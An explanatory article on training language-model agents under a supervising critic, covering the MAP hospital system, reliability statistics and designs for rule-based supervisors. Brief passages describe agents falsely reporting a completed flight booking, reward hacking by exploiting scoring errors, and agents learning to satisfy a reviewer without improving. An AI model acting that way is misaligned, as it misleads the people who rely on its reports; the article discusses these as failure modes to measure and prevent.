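# Training language-model agents under a supervising "chief" agent

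## What a chief agent does, and the terms needed to follow it

A chief agent is a language model that checks the conclusions of other language-model agents against written guidelines and returns structured criticism, which developers use to train those agents. The name comes from a hospital decision-support system described in *MAP* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025). Other researchers have built much the same arrangement but call the chief a critic, coach, advisor or verifier. The agents that a chief reviews are called subordinate agents, and its written criticism is called a critique.

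In an example from Chen and colleagues, a diagnosis agent reads a patient's history and radiology report and settles on a disease, but its reasoning leaves out a lung nodule mentioned in the report. The chief compares the diagnosis with clinical guidelines, checks whether the evidence supports it, and tells the agent that it left out the nodule, which seems relevant. The agent has to reconsider, and the developers train the system under this guidance. In MAP, the training adjusted only the component that fetches similar past cases and guidelines, not the language models. Other systems train the language model too.

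### Agents and trajectories

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. An agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software the harness. The harness passes inputs to the model, carries out the tool calls the model writes (such as searching a database or running a program) and returns the results. A trajectory is the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the reasoning, actions and results.

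An agent can end a trajectory by reporting something that didn't happen. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says in its last message that it has booked a flight, but the airline's database may hold no reservation. A chief that reads only that message cannot catch the error.

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formal description of an agent. At step *t* the agent is in a state *s<sub>t</sub>*, which consists of the task description and every action and observation so far. The agent is a policy, π, which gives the probability of each possible next action *a<sub>t</sub>* in that state. The action and the environment's response become part of the next state, and the agent acts again.

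### Changing the prompt and changing the weights

A model's output depends on its prompt, which is the text it is given, and its weights, which are the numbers in the network that training sets. A critique can change either. If the chief's note about the nodule is only added to the prompt, the agent may correct this diagnosis. But the next patient's conversation starts without the note, so the agent is just as likely to overlook a nodule again. Training changes the weights, so its effects, good or bad, carry over to new patients.

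The two can occur in one system. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes a method, Caddie, in which a chief (called a "critic" in the paper) adds its critique as an extra message partway through a task. Training updates the chief's weights based on how the subordinate agent's tasks turn out after the advice, and never changes the subordinate agent's weights.

Developers have two main ways to change weights. In supervised fine-tuning they show the model examples of good output and adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce them. For the nodule case, an example might be the same patient record followed by a diagnosis that takes the nodule into account. Reinforcement learning needs no model answer. The agent makes its own attempts, each attempt earns a number, the reward, and the training algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever earned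 more. As Hong and colleagues write it, the aim is to find the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a<sub>t</sub>* in state *s<sub>t</sub>*, the expectation averages over the trajectories that the policy produces, and γ is a discount factor that usually makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a textbook treatment of both kinds of training for language models.

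In many agent tasks the only reward comes at the end. If a forty-step trajectory fails, the result is one low number that doesn't show which step went wrong. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it is a major reason for using written critiques. In Hong and colleagues' method, the agent proposes an action, and the chief (again called a "critic") predicts what would follow from it and explains why the action is good or bad. The model then uses the explanation to write a better action. Fine-tuning teaches the agent to produce the better action straight away, without a critique. The same underlying model fills all of these roles, under different prompts.

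### Chief, judge and manager

A judge is a language model that returns a verdict or a score on finished work. Given the faulty diagnosis, a judge might return "incorrect" or 2 out of 10, where a chief would mention the nodule. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that a score contains far less information than a critique. Some judges write out their reasoning before they score, but training typically discards the reasoning and keeps the number. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a number, so judges are very common in training. Training on a score also makes reward hacking possible, which means the agent raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better.

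Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that a judge does more damage by approving a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one, because approval teaches the agent that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejection only withholds a reward. In their set-up, a critic reads an answer and argues for or against it, and a weaker model, the judge, reads the argument and gives the verdict. On three of the five pairs of models they tried, adding the critic cut the judge's rate of approving wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. On the other two pairs, it did not significantly improve the verdicts.

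A chief also has to judge work. *Critique-RL* (2025) separates two skills: telling good work from bad, and giving feedback that helps fix the bad work. Many methods for training chiefs rely on an outside check to identify the wrong answers first, so the chief doesn't need the first skill. Without that check, a chief that gives excellent advice can still spoil good work by objecting to it.

A manager agent hands out tasks and decides who acts next, but does not check whether the work is right. The moderator in *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is almost purely a manager. Several language models read a solution to a problem and argue over its defects, while the moderator chooses who speaks, what they should address and when the discussion ends. It never sees the problem or the solution. The designers feared that a moderator with access to the solution would form its own opinion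 and stop calling on the models that disagreed. The models on the panel do the chief's work, because they read the solution and write down what is wrong with it. The moderator is not entirely a manager, because it also writes up the panel's consensus.

### Supervision in training and supervision in use

MAP's chief takes part only in training, and the other agents handle test patients without it. Caddie's chief is present while the agent does its task. An experiment by Wang and colleagues also provides critiques during the task, by having a model read a list of its own mistakes and try the problem again.

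A chief that supervises an agent during use adds model calls to every task and helps only while it is present. If the chief is used only in training, no extra calls are needed afterwards, but the agent must have learned what the chief taught. Results for one arrangement are therefore weak evidence about the other. An agent that corrects an answer after reading a critique has shown that it can follow a critique, but it may make the same mistake later.

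The chief can also have more information during training. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) prints the prompt for a chief that guides an agent as it learns. The chief receives the task, several rounds of the agent's interaction with its environment, and the official final score, and it must write only faults and directions for improvement. The official score does not exist yet when an agent is halfway through a live task. Information that the chief sees and the subordinate does not, such as this score, is called privileged information.

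### Reliability

An agent's reliability is how often its work is correct on tasks it has not seen before, including how rarely it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Comparing accuracy before and after a review does not measure how often the review corrupts right answers, because the change in accuracy reflects only the net result, which is the number of wrong answers repaired minus the number of right answers corrupted.

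Su and Su (2026), in *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback*, counted the two separately. A small language model solved 200 school mathematics problems and then revised each solution once, under three kinds of review. The first was a general request to check the work. The second added a list of the false equations that an exact calculator had found in the solution. The third, "scoped" review listed a false equation only if a second language model had labelled it as something the solution asserts, since a solution may also quote a false equation or state one in order to reject it. No chief took part in training the model, so the experiment concerns feedback given while a model is in use.

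Wang and colleagues ran a larger test on competition mathematics. Their panel flagged 877 solutions, 505 of which had the right final answer. The model that wrote the flagged solutions then tried each problem again. In one condition it received only the locations of the suspect steps, and in the other it also received a written diagnosis and a severity for each step.

| Study | Feedback | Right before | Repaired | Corrupted | Right after |
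|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and Su | General request | 124 of 200 | 2 | 1 | 125 |
| Su and Su | All false equations | 124 of 200 | 5 | 3 | 126 |
| Su and Su | Scoped | 124 of 200 | 1 | 0 | 125 |
| Wang and colleagues | Locations only | 505 of 877 | 146 | 27 | 624 |
| Wang and colleagues | Locations, diagnosis and severity | 505 of 877 | 181 | 18 | 668 |

The three reviews in the school mathematics experiment had similar accuracy, but the full list of false equations caused three right answers to be changed to wrong ones, while the scoped list caused none. The numbers are small, and zero such changes in 124 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.9%. The scoped list also led to fewer wrong answers being corrected.

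In the competition experiment, accuracy on the flagged solutions rose from 57.6% to 76.2% with the full critique, but 18 right answers became wrong. Wang and colleagues did not run a retry without feedback, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt alone. The comparison between the two kinds of feedback, where the fuller critique corrected more wrong answers and spoiled fewer right ones, does not have this weakness.

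Average accuracy also hides how consistent an agent is on each task. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. Both are 50% accurate, but only the first succeeds predictably enough for a user to learn when to trust it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this consistency by running each task several times and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0. Anthropic similarly notes that an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

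Rabanser and colleagues treat such consistency as one dimension of reliability. The others are robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its results) and safety (limits on how much harm a failure does). Their definition is narrower in that it excludes accuracy. They also leave safety out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. When they tested 15 models on two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that measurement should cover the whole trajectory, since an agent can do damage on the way to a correct result.

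Developers can check for lost abilities with what Anthropic calls a regression evaluation, a set of tasks that the agent already passes nearly 100% of the time. They rerun it after each change to the agent. A drop in the pass rate reveals lost abilities even when the agent's overall accuracy has gone up.

### History

Researchers trained language models to criticise before the chief agent existed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI fine-tuned models to write critiques of summaries, and people given these critiques found about 50% more flaws. The models' ability to describe flaws showed no clear sign of catching up with their ability to detect them, which suggests that their critiques left out relevant knowledge. Later that year, *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, introduced written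 principles. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model suggests an app. Asked how its reply was harmful, the model answers that hacking the network invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. It then rewrites the reply as a warning against doing so. The researchers fine-tuned a model on such rewritten replies. For the reinforcement learning that followed, a model compared pairs of replies against the principles, and these comparisons helped to train a second model that supplied the reward. This method has most of the parts of a chief agent, except that the model criticised its own work.

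*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) presents CriticGPT, a separate OpenAI model for reviewing code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and rated critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used the ratings to train the critic with reinforcement learning. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models caught more bugs than OpenAI's paid code reviewers, but also reported nonexistent bugs much more often. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The critiques were meant to improve the training data for later models. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, because they judged it too expensive to test this by training models with and without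 the critiques. They noted that the assumption could fail if a critic introduced consistent biases of its own into the data.

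## The hospital system that introduced the chief agent, and how to test such a system

MAP, short for Multi-Agent Inpatient Pathways, is a research system that decides which department should take a hospital patient, what kind of disease the patient has, and what kind of treatment to give. Chen and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, released it in March 2025 with a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known answers. MAP diagnosed patients far more accurately than the models they compared it with. Their results do not show how much of that gain came from the chief agent, and finding out would require a different experiment.

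### The benchmark

The benchmark contains 51,274 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each case includes basic facts about the patient, a medical history and a radiology report. Chen and colleagues held out 1,000 cases for testing and used the rest for training.

The system makes all three decisions by choosing from a list. Triage has nine options, all intensive care or similar units. Treatment has sixteen, such as neurosurgery or general medical treatment. For diagnosis, Chen and colleagues sorted 1,298 original disease labels into 17 broad categories, such as "diseases of the respiratory system". A diagnosis counts as right if it matches the category on record, so the system never has to name the exact disease.

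### How MAP handles a patient

The triage agent reads the radiology report and the medical history and assigns the patient to a department. A diagnosis agent in that department receives the triage agent's output and the patient's record, reasons step by step and chooses a disease category. The treatment agent then picks a treatment, using the patient's record and both earlier analyses. An early mistake can therefore mislead later agents.

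The agents communicate in messages with three fields. The context field summarises the task and the conversation so far. The thinking field contains the agent's reasoning, and the answer field gives its decision in standard medical terms, with a code from the International Classification of Diseases. A chief needs the thinking field to supervise well, because from the answer alone it could object to the chosen category but could not tell that the agent had ignored a finding.

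Two other components control what the agents read. The record review module removes parts of the medical history that have little to do with the radiology report. It uses ClinicalBERT, a small language model for clinical text, to turn the history and the report into lists of numbers, scores how similar they are, and drops history that scores below 0.1. The retrieval module searches a library of past patient cases and NICE guidelines (clinical guidance for the health service in England), then gives the agent the ten documents most similar to the current case.

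In one published example, a woman's history includes hepatitis B, high blood pressure and gastritis, and her chest X-ray suggests bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs. LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave most weight to the hepatitis when working alone and chose "certain infectious and parasitic diseases". MAP, which runs on the same model, chose respiratory disease on the grounds that her history did not indicate the bleeding.

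### What the chief does in training

The chief has its own access to past cases and NICE guidelines. It looks up relevant documents and checks whether enough evidence supports a diagnosis, whether the diagnosis agrees with clinical guidelines, and whether the agent followed standard diagnostic procedure. When a check fails, the chief writes down the specific fault. In the example of the overlooked lung nodule, it writes that the nodule "seems relevant to this case but was not considered in the diagnostic reasoning". This message identifies the missing fact and where to find it, but leaves the agent to work out the right category. Chen and colleagues made up the message as an illustration, and they print no critiques from the actual training.

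In one passage of the paper, the chief judges triage, diagnosis and treatment, but in another it supervises only the diagnosis agent. The paper also does not specify whether the chief is given the recorded diagnosis. If it is, its critiques could pass on the right answer as well as medical reasoning.

All four agents use LLaMA-3-8B, so the chief has no more medical knowledge than the agents it supervises, apart from what it looks up. Training left LLaMA-3-8B frozen and adjusted only the retrieval module, mainly to teach the system to filter out past cases that resemble the patient's but do not help with the diagnosis. The chief is not used at inference.

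Chen and colleagues do not explain how the chief's guidance enters the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce, so anyone rebuilding MAP from their description would have to guess. The guidance is text about a patient, but the trainable parameters belong to the component that supplies documents. Perhaps the diagnosis agent reconsiders after reading the guidance, and its improved reasoning becomes part of a training example. Or perhaps the chief's verdict on a diagnosis serves as a label for the documents used to reach it.

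Freezing the language model also limits what the chief can teach. In the nodule example, the agent already had the radiology report but overlooked part of it. A better retrieval module cannot make the agent read more carefully, though it could help indirectly, for instance by fetching a past case in which a nodule turned out to matter.

### Results

On the 1,000 test cases, MAP chose the recorded diagnosis 78.1% of the time. LLaMA-3-8B on its own scored 49.3%. The best comparison model, the medical model HuatuoGPT2-13B, scored 53.0%, so the headline gain is 25.1 percentage points. Two much larger medical models, Meditron-70B and Clinical-Camel-70B, scored 50.9% and 47.5%. The terms of the MIMIC database forbid sending its records to outside services, so Chen and colleagues could not test GPT-4 or other models that ran only on their owners' servers.

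Three clinicians with 5 to 15 years of experience also answered 100 of the test cases as multiple-choice questions. MAP's accuracy was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than theirs. However, MAP had trained on about 50,000 cases from the same hospital, so it could have learned how that hospital assigns and labels its patients, whereas the clinicians had only the written record.

A second measure makes the gap look smaller. Chen and colleagues compared each set of answers with the hospital's records using an intraclass correlation, a statistic for agreement between raters. MAP scored 0.81, and the clinicians scored 0.80, 0.67 and 0.68, so one clinician agreed with the records almost as well as MAP did. The caption of the accompanying chart omits the 0.80. The statistic suits disease categories poorly, because it is meant for numerical measurements and the categories have no natural order.

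*Evaluation and Enhancement of Large Language Models for In-Patient Diagnostic Support* appears to be an earlier version of the same work. It uses the same number of cases and describes a system called MAIDS, which has a chief in each department. Its reported gains were smaller, at 20.7% over the best existing model and 2% to 4% over three clinicians. Chen and colleagues do not discuss what changed.

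### Why the gain cannot be credited to the chief

MAP differs from LLaMA-3-8B alone in at least five ways. It divides the work among several agents, filters the medical history, retrieves similar cases and guidelines, was trained on tens of thousands of cases, and had a chief agent during that training. The 28.8-point difference between the two is the combined effect of all of these differences.

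Training on the benchmark's own cases could account for much of it. Chen and colleagues say they evaluated the comparison models on the benchmark but do not mention training them on its cases. A model without such training has to guess how the hospital's records map onto the 17 categories, two of which have almost the same name: "symptoms, signs and abnormal clinical and laboratory findings", with and without the words "not elsewhere classified". It may also answer in an unsuitable form. Meditron-70B, for example, listed four categories, including the right one, for the woman with bleeding in the lungs, and Chen and colleagues do not explain how they scored such answers.

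Retrieval is another strong candidate for explaining the gain. A program that found the ten most similar past cases and chose their most common diagnosis might do fairly well without a language model, and it would be an easy baseline to add. The record filter, which removes irrelevant history, could explain some of the gain too. In the lung-bleeding example, MAP did better because it set aside an irrelevant history.

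Researchers usually separate such effects with an ablation, in which they remove one component and measure how much performance falls. Chen and colleagues did this for the record filter, the retrieval module and the "expert guidance module", which contains the chief. They chart the results on eight measures and report consistent improvements "in most scenarios", but the text doesn't state how much accuracy MAP loses when only the chief is removed. This ablation is the most relevant evidence in the study, and the 25.1-point gain can't replace it.

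### Comparisons that would isolate the chief

To measure the chief's effect, developers can train several versions of the system that differ only in the feedback they receive. First they collect one set of diagnoses from the untrained system and have the chief review it once, saving every critique. Then they train each version on the same cases, with the same retrieval library and record filter, and test it without a chief.

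| Version | What training uses |
|---|---|
| No chief | The cases and their recorded diagnoses |
| Second attempt | The same, plus a new attempt at each diagnosis that the chief faulted, with no explanation |
| Corrected answer | The same, plus the right category for each of those diagnoses, with no explanation |
| Self-critique | The same, plus the diagnosis agent's own critique of its work |
| Chief | The same, plus the chief's critique |

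Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, ran several of these comparisons on agents that shop online and handle customer service.

The difference between "chief" and "no chief" is the total effect of adding a chief, including the effect of any extra attempts. Comparing "chief" with "second attempt" removes the effect of the extra attempts. Wang and colleagues' retry experiment had no "second attempt" condition.

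The corrected-answer version tests whether the explanation adds anything once the agent has the right answer. In MAP, the recorded diagnoses already give the right answer for every training case, so this version would differ from "no chief" only in giving extra weight to the cases the chief faulted. The comparison matters more in tasks such as customer service, where the right action at each step isn't recorded and somebody has to write the corrections.

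Self-critique is an especially useful comparison for MAP, because the chief and the diagnosis agent are the same language model. When the agent reviews its own work, it should have the same guidelines and past cases as the chief. If it then learns as much as it would from the chief, the benefit comes from reviewing, and a separate chief is unnecessary. Developers could also train a version on the documents that the chief looked up, without its critique, to check whether the documents provide most of the benefit.

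#### Matching the computing cost

A chief uses computing power that developers could use in other ways. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) reports that current agent systems brought modest gains in performance while processing more than ten times as much text and taking more than twice as long. A fair test has to compare the agent system with what the same resources would achieve without the agents.

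MAP's chief uses computing only during training. Developers would count the text that the chief reads and writes, add any revisions by the diagnosis agent, and give the "no chief" version the same amount of computing, perhaps through extra passes over the data or several attempts at each case. Comparing the whole of MAP with LLaMA-3-8B alone also requires matching the computing used at inference, since MAP uses several agents and long retrieved documents for each patient. To match this, LLaMA-3-8B could answer each case several times and return its most common answer.

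#### Choosing a gold check

A gold check is a trusted measure of correctness that plays no part in training. The chief's approval cannot serve as one, because agents may learn to satisfy the chief without becoming more accurate. MAP's 1,000 held-out cases are a reasonable gold check if their answers are not in the retrieval library or available to the chief.

The hospital module of MIMIC-IV covers 546,028 hospital stays by 223,452 people, or about 2.4 stays each. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they kept all of a patient's stays on one side of the split between training and test cases. If they did not, the retrieval module might answer some test cases by finding the same patient's previous stay, which splitting by patient would prevent.

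Recorded answers are also an imperfect standard. For triage and treatment, they show what the hospital did, which may not have been the only sensible choice. In one published example, LLaMA-3-8B sends a man with a large blood clot in the lungs to the coronary care unit, while MAP chooses the medical intensive care unit. A model that learns from past records which unit this hospital uses is partly learning local practice. A matching diagnosis also does not show that the reasoning was sound, since an agent could overlook the lung nodule and still choose respiratory disease. Because the chief checks evidence and procedure, developers should also have clinicians read a sample of the reasoning without knowing which version produced it.

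### How far a score can be off by chance

An accuracy figure depends partly on which cases happened to be in the test set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions and estimates how much the score would vary from sample to sample. For answers that are either right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent cases is

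$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The score on a single case is 1 or 0 and has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* cases divides the variance by *n*. Taking the square root gives the standard error, which is in the same units as the score. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error.

If a system is 78% accurate on 1,000 cases, the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000), or about 0.013. The margin is about 2.6 percentage points, so the plausible range is roughly 75% to 81%. On 100 cases, the same accuracy has a margin of about 8 points and a range of 70% to 86%. With a tenth of the cases, the margin is about three times as wide, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases.

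The standard error of the difference between two systems' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. MAP and HuatuoGPT2-13B differ by 25.1 points, with a margin of about 4, which is too large a gap to be explained by chance. But the gap may not be due to the chief, because the systems differ in many other ways, and more test cases would not remove those differences.

Results for single diseases are much less certain. Chen and colleagues highlight mental and behavioural disorders, where they report 79.86% for MAP, 42.31% for Meditron-70B and 38.46% for HuatuoGPT2-13B. The two lower figures match 11 and 10 right answers out of 26, which suggests the group of patients was very small. With 26 cases, Meditron's score would have a margin of error of about 19 points. No number of right answers out of 26 gives 79.86%, so Chen and colleagues may have tested MAP on different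 cases or averaged several runs.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but two stays by the same patient are not. For such data, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which allows for similar results within a group. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

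The margin applies to how MAP would do on more patients like those in the benchmark. They were all treated at a single American hospital, so the margin doesn't cover patients elsewhere either.

### What pairing the cases changes

The chief's own effect is likely to be much smaller than 25 points, so chance matters more when measuring it. Suppose MAP scores 78% on 1,000 cases and a version trained without the chief scores 75%. Treated as two separate scores, they differ by 3 points with a margin of error of 3.7 points, so the true difference could easily be zero.

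But both versions answered the same 1,000 cases. Some cases are easy for both and some are hard for both, and these tell us nothing about which version is better. A paired analysis subtracts one version's score from the other's on each case, so that the shared difficulty cancels out. In Miller's notation the standard error becomes

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B\,\text{Corr}(s_A, s_B)}$$

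where the last term contains the correlation between the two versions' scores across cases. The more often they succeed and fail on the same cases, the narrower the margin. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in uncertainty, since it needs no new data.

Two invented outcomes show how much can depend on it. Both have the same accuracies, 78% with the chief and 75% without.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
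|---|---|---|
| Right in both versions | 730 | 600 |
| Right only with the chief | 50 | 180 |
| Right only without the chief | 20 | 150 |
| Wrong in both versions | 200 | 70 |
| Gain from the chief, with 95% margin | 3.0 ± 1.6 points | 3.0 ± 3.6 points |

The versions differ on only 70 cases in outcome A, where the chief's advantage is clear, but on 330 in outcome B, where pairing hardly helps. The counts also matter for reliability. In outcome B, the chief corrected 180 answers but introduced errors in 150 that the system would otherwise have got right. A hospital might reject that version even if a larger test confirmed the 3-point gain, particularly if the new errors were more dangerous than the old ones.

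Such counts also help in planning a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points, developers would need about 600 cases if the versions disagree as rarely as in outcome A, and about 2,900 if they disagree as often as in outcome B. A small pilot can give an estimate of how often they disagree.

The comparison with clinicians can also be paired, because MAP and the clinicians answered the same 100 cases. If MAP scored 78% and a clinician 67%, an unpaired analysis would give a difference of 11 points with a margin of error of 12 points. Pairing could narrow that margin enough to rule out a difference of zero. Chen and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.0067, which would be strong evidence of a difference, but they do not name the test they used.

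### Chance in training, and several comparisons at once

Pairing controls for the choice of test cases but not for chance in training. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting conditions produce slightly different systems, so developers who train each version only once can mistake a lucky run for an effect of the chief. They should train each version several times and check whether the gain appears consistently.

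Answers can also vary from one attempt to the next, as Chen and colleagues note. Miller recommends running each case several times and averaging the scores. In an example where difficulty is spread evenly, two attempts per case cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. But repeated attempts are not new cases, so treating 1,000 cases with four attempts each as 4,000 cases would make the margin of error too narrow.

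With five versions there are ten possible pairs to compare. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that testing every pair creates a multiple-comparisons problem, because each additional test makes at least one false alarm more likely. The paper proposes a single statistical model for all the systems. A simpler precaution is to choose the important comparisons, such as "chief" against "no chief" and "chief" against "self-critique", before seeing any results, and to require stronger evidence for each.

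*A Calibrated Instrument* describes two ways to check an experiment. A null test compares two samples of the same model and should find no difference. Here, developers could train the "no chief" version twice and run the full analysis on the pair. A positive control tests a change with a known effect. For example, a version trained on a tenth of the cases should do worse, and an experiment that can't detect the effect of so much less training data would probably miss the effect of a chief.

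The same work sets equivalence bounds, which matter if the chief seems to make no difference, because failing to find a gain does not show that there is none. Developers can decide beforehand on the smallest gain that would justify the chief's cost, say 1 point, and then check whether the estimated gain plus its margin of error is below it. With 1,000 cases and as much disagreement as in outcome A, the margin is 1.6 points, too wide to rule out a 1-point gain. With 5,000 cases it would be about 0.7, and holding out that many would still leave more than 46,000 of the benchmark's cases for training.

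## What the chief should be shown and what it should say

A test that compares training with and without a chief shows only whether that particular chief helps. If the chief reads the wrong material or writes vague replies, the test may find no gain even though a better-equipped chief would have helped. Developers therefore have to decide before the test what information the chief receives and what form its reply takes.

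Suppose a language-model agent handles refunds for an online shop. The shop's policy is to refund money only if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery, and to offer store credit after that. On 20 June a customer writes that some $80 headphones arrived a couple of weeks ago and have stopped working. The agent immediately refunds the money. But the shop's records show that the headphones arrived on 3 May, 48 days earlier, so the refund broke the policy. The chief needs both the policy and the delivery date to catch this mistake.

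### Turning guidelines into tests

A company policy or a clinical guideline can run to many pages, but only a few lines apply to any one step. MAP's chief looked up relevant passages of the NICE guidelines and then had to work out what they required of the agent. Developers can do more of this interpretation in advance by rewriting the guidelines as tests with definite answers. The refund clause, for example, becomes three tests: Did the agent look up the delivery date before refunding? Did the customer ask within 30 days of that date? If the customer asked later, did the agent offer store credit instead of money?

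In *DxDirector*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the policies of top-level Chinese hospitals in this way, as rules for a supervisor that watches a diagnostic agent in use but has no part in training it. The rules, which medical specialists reviewed, describe dangerous situations such as critical test results, signs of a stroke, suicidal intentions, or an attempt by the agent to start a prescription. Each rule has a definition with explicit thresholds, a severity (red for urgent, green for routine), and a field indicating whether a physician must take over.

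At each step of a diagnosis, a ranking model compares the agent's latest reasoning and any new results with the full set of rules and picks the ten that match best. The supervisor, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then receives a three-part prompt. The first part contains the patient's complaint, the facts gathered so far and the current goal. The second lists the ten rules as short conditions and thresholds. The third tells the supervisor to decide whether the situation is red. If a laboratory reports a potassium level of 6.8 mmol/L, for instance, the supervisor can compare that number with a threshold instead of recalling what level is dangerous. When the supervisor returns "red", the agent stops, and a physician receives the recent facts and the matching rules.

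Xu and colleagues tested the supervisor by adding dangers to 500 benchmark cases. It caught 98.6% of the dangerous cases, and 92.5% of its alarms were correct. In a second test, it also raised the alarm for all ten real emergency patients. However, added dangers may be easier to spot than real ones, and a test on ten critically ill patients doesn't measure how often the supervisor would interrupt a routine case. They report no comparison with a supervisor that reads the full policies, so the benefit of selecting ten rules and adding thresholds is unknown.

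Selecting rules also has a risk, because the supervisor cannot apply a rule that the ranking model fails to pick. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a chief (a "verifier") that avoids this problem. A language model turns the policy into a separate checklist for each tool the agent can use, so a refund tool would always come with the refund checklist. The chief sees both the checklist and the original policy. Whenever the agent tries to change something, the chief marks each requirement as met or not met, then either allows the action or blocks it and names the missing step. Actions that only look something up skip the review, which saves computing. This chief also runs while the agent is in use.

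Some guidelines are hard to turn into tests because it is unclear when they have been broken. *interwhen* (2026) gives the examples "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction". *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) adds that ambiguous wording can lead to incomplete or wrong rules, and that a language model may invent a plausible rule that the policy does not contain. A person should compare the tests with the policy before training starts, because a chief with a wrong test would repeat the same wrong criticism across thousands of training examples.

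### Letting the chief check the facts

A chief that had the refund tests but could read only the conversation would still get the case half right. It could see that the agent never looked up the order, but not that the customer was wrong about the date, so it might conclude that the refund was allowed.

In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) let a chief (a "critic") inspect the agent's environment directly. In their main benchmark, AppWorld, an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. When the chief has to review a step, software restores a copy of the apps to their state at that moment. The chief explores the copy with tools and is instructed not to change anything. It then writes a critique covering the task's requirements, the truthfulness of the work so far, anything blocking progress and the main problem, ending with a verdict of correct or incorrect. If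 the work is incorrect, the chief adds one corrected next step as code, and the agent receives the critique and the code. If the chief finds nothing wrong, it sends no message. The agent's weights never change, so the experiment concerns supervision while the agent is in use, not training.

A separate program, the monitor, chose which attempts to interrupt and at which step. In one version it restarted a finished attempt from the chosen step, and in the other it stepped in while the agent was working. Li and colleagues compared the critic with other kinds of help. The most successful was an advisor that did not inspect the apps but had a note of mistakes the agent had often made on earlier tasks. The table shows the gain over leaving the agent alone, in points on each benchmark's own scale, with Google's Gemma 4 31B as the agent.

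| Benchmark | Critic, after finishing | Critic, while working | Advisor with note, after finishing | Advisor with note, while working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (apps) | 2.2 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 5.6 | 2.7 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 5.1 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

The critic helped in all six comparisons but did worse than the advisor in each. It also used more tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). On AppWorld it read and wrote about 6,300 tokens per intervention, compared with about 3,600 for the advisor.

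These results leave open whether inspecting the apps helps, because Li and colleagues did not test the same critic without access to them. The advisor also had an advantage, since the agent received the note of common mistakes and kept it for the rest of the task. Still, such a note takes little work to write from failed attempts, and the results are a good reason to give one to a chief.

The chief also needs the history of the task. The same refund command may be forbidden before the customer confirms the refund and allowed after. *PolicyGuard* points out that a chief without the history will inevitably misjudge some of these commands.

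### Showing the chief the answer

A chief can find errors without privileged information such as the correct answer. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested a stronger model on mathematics problems it could usually solve, but made it continue from the opening part of a weaker model's incorrect solution. As that part got longer, the stronger model's success rate fell from 82% to 29%, and it often reached the weaker model's wrong answer. When it was asked to list the errors instead, between 73% and 81% of those it listed were real, however rarely it could complete the solution correctly. The test did not count the errors the model missed.

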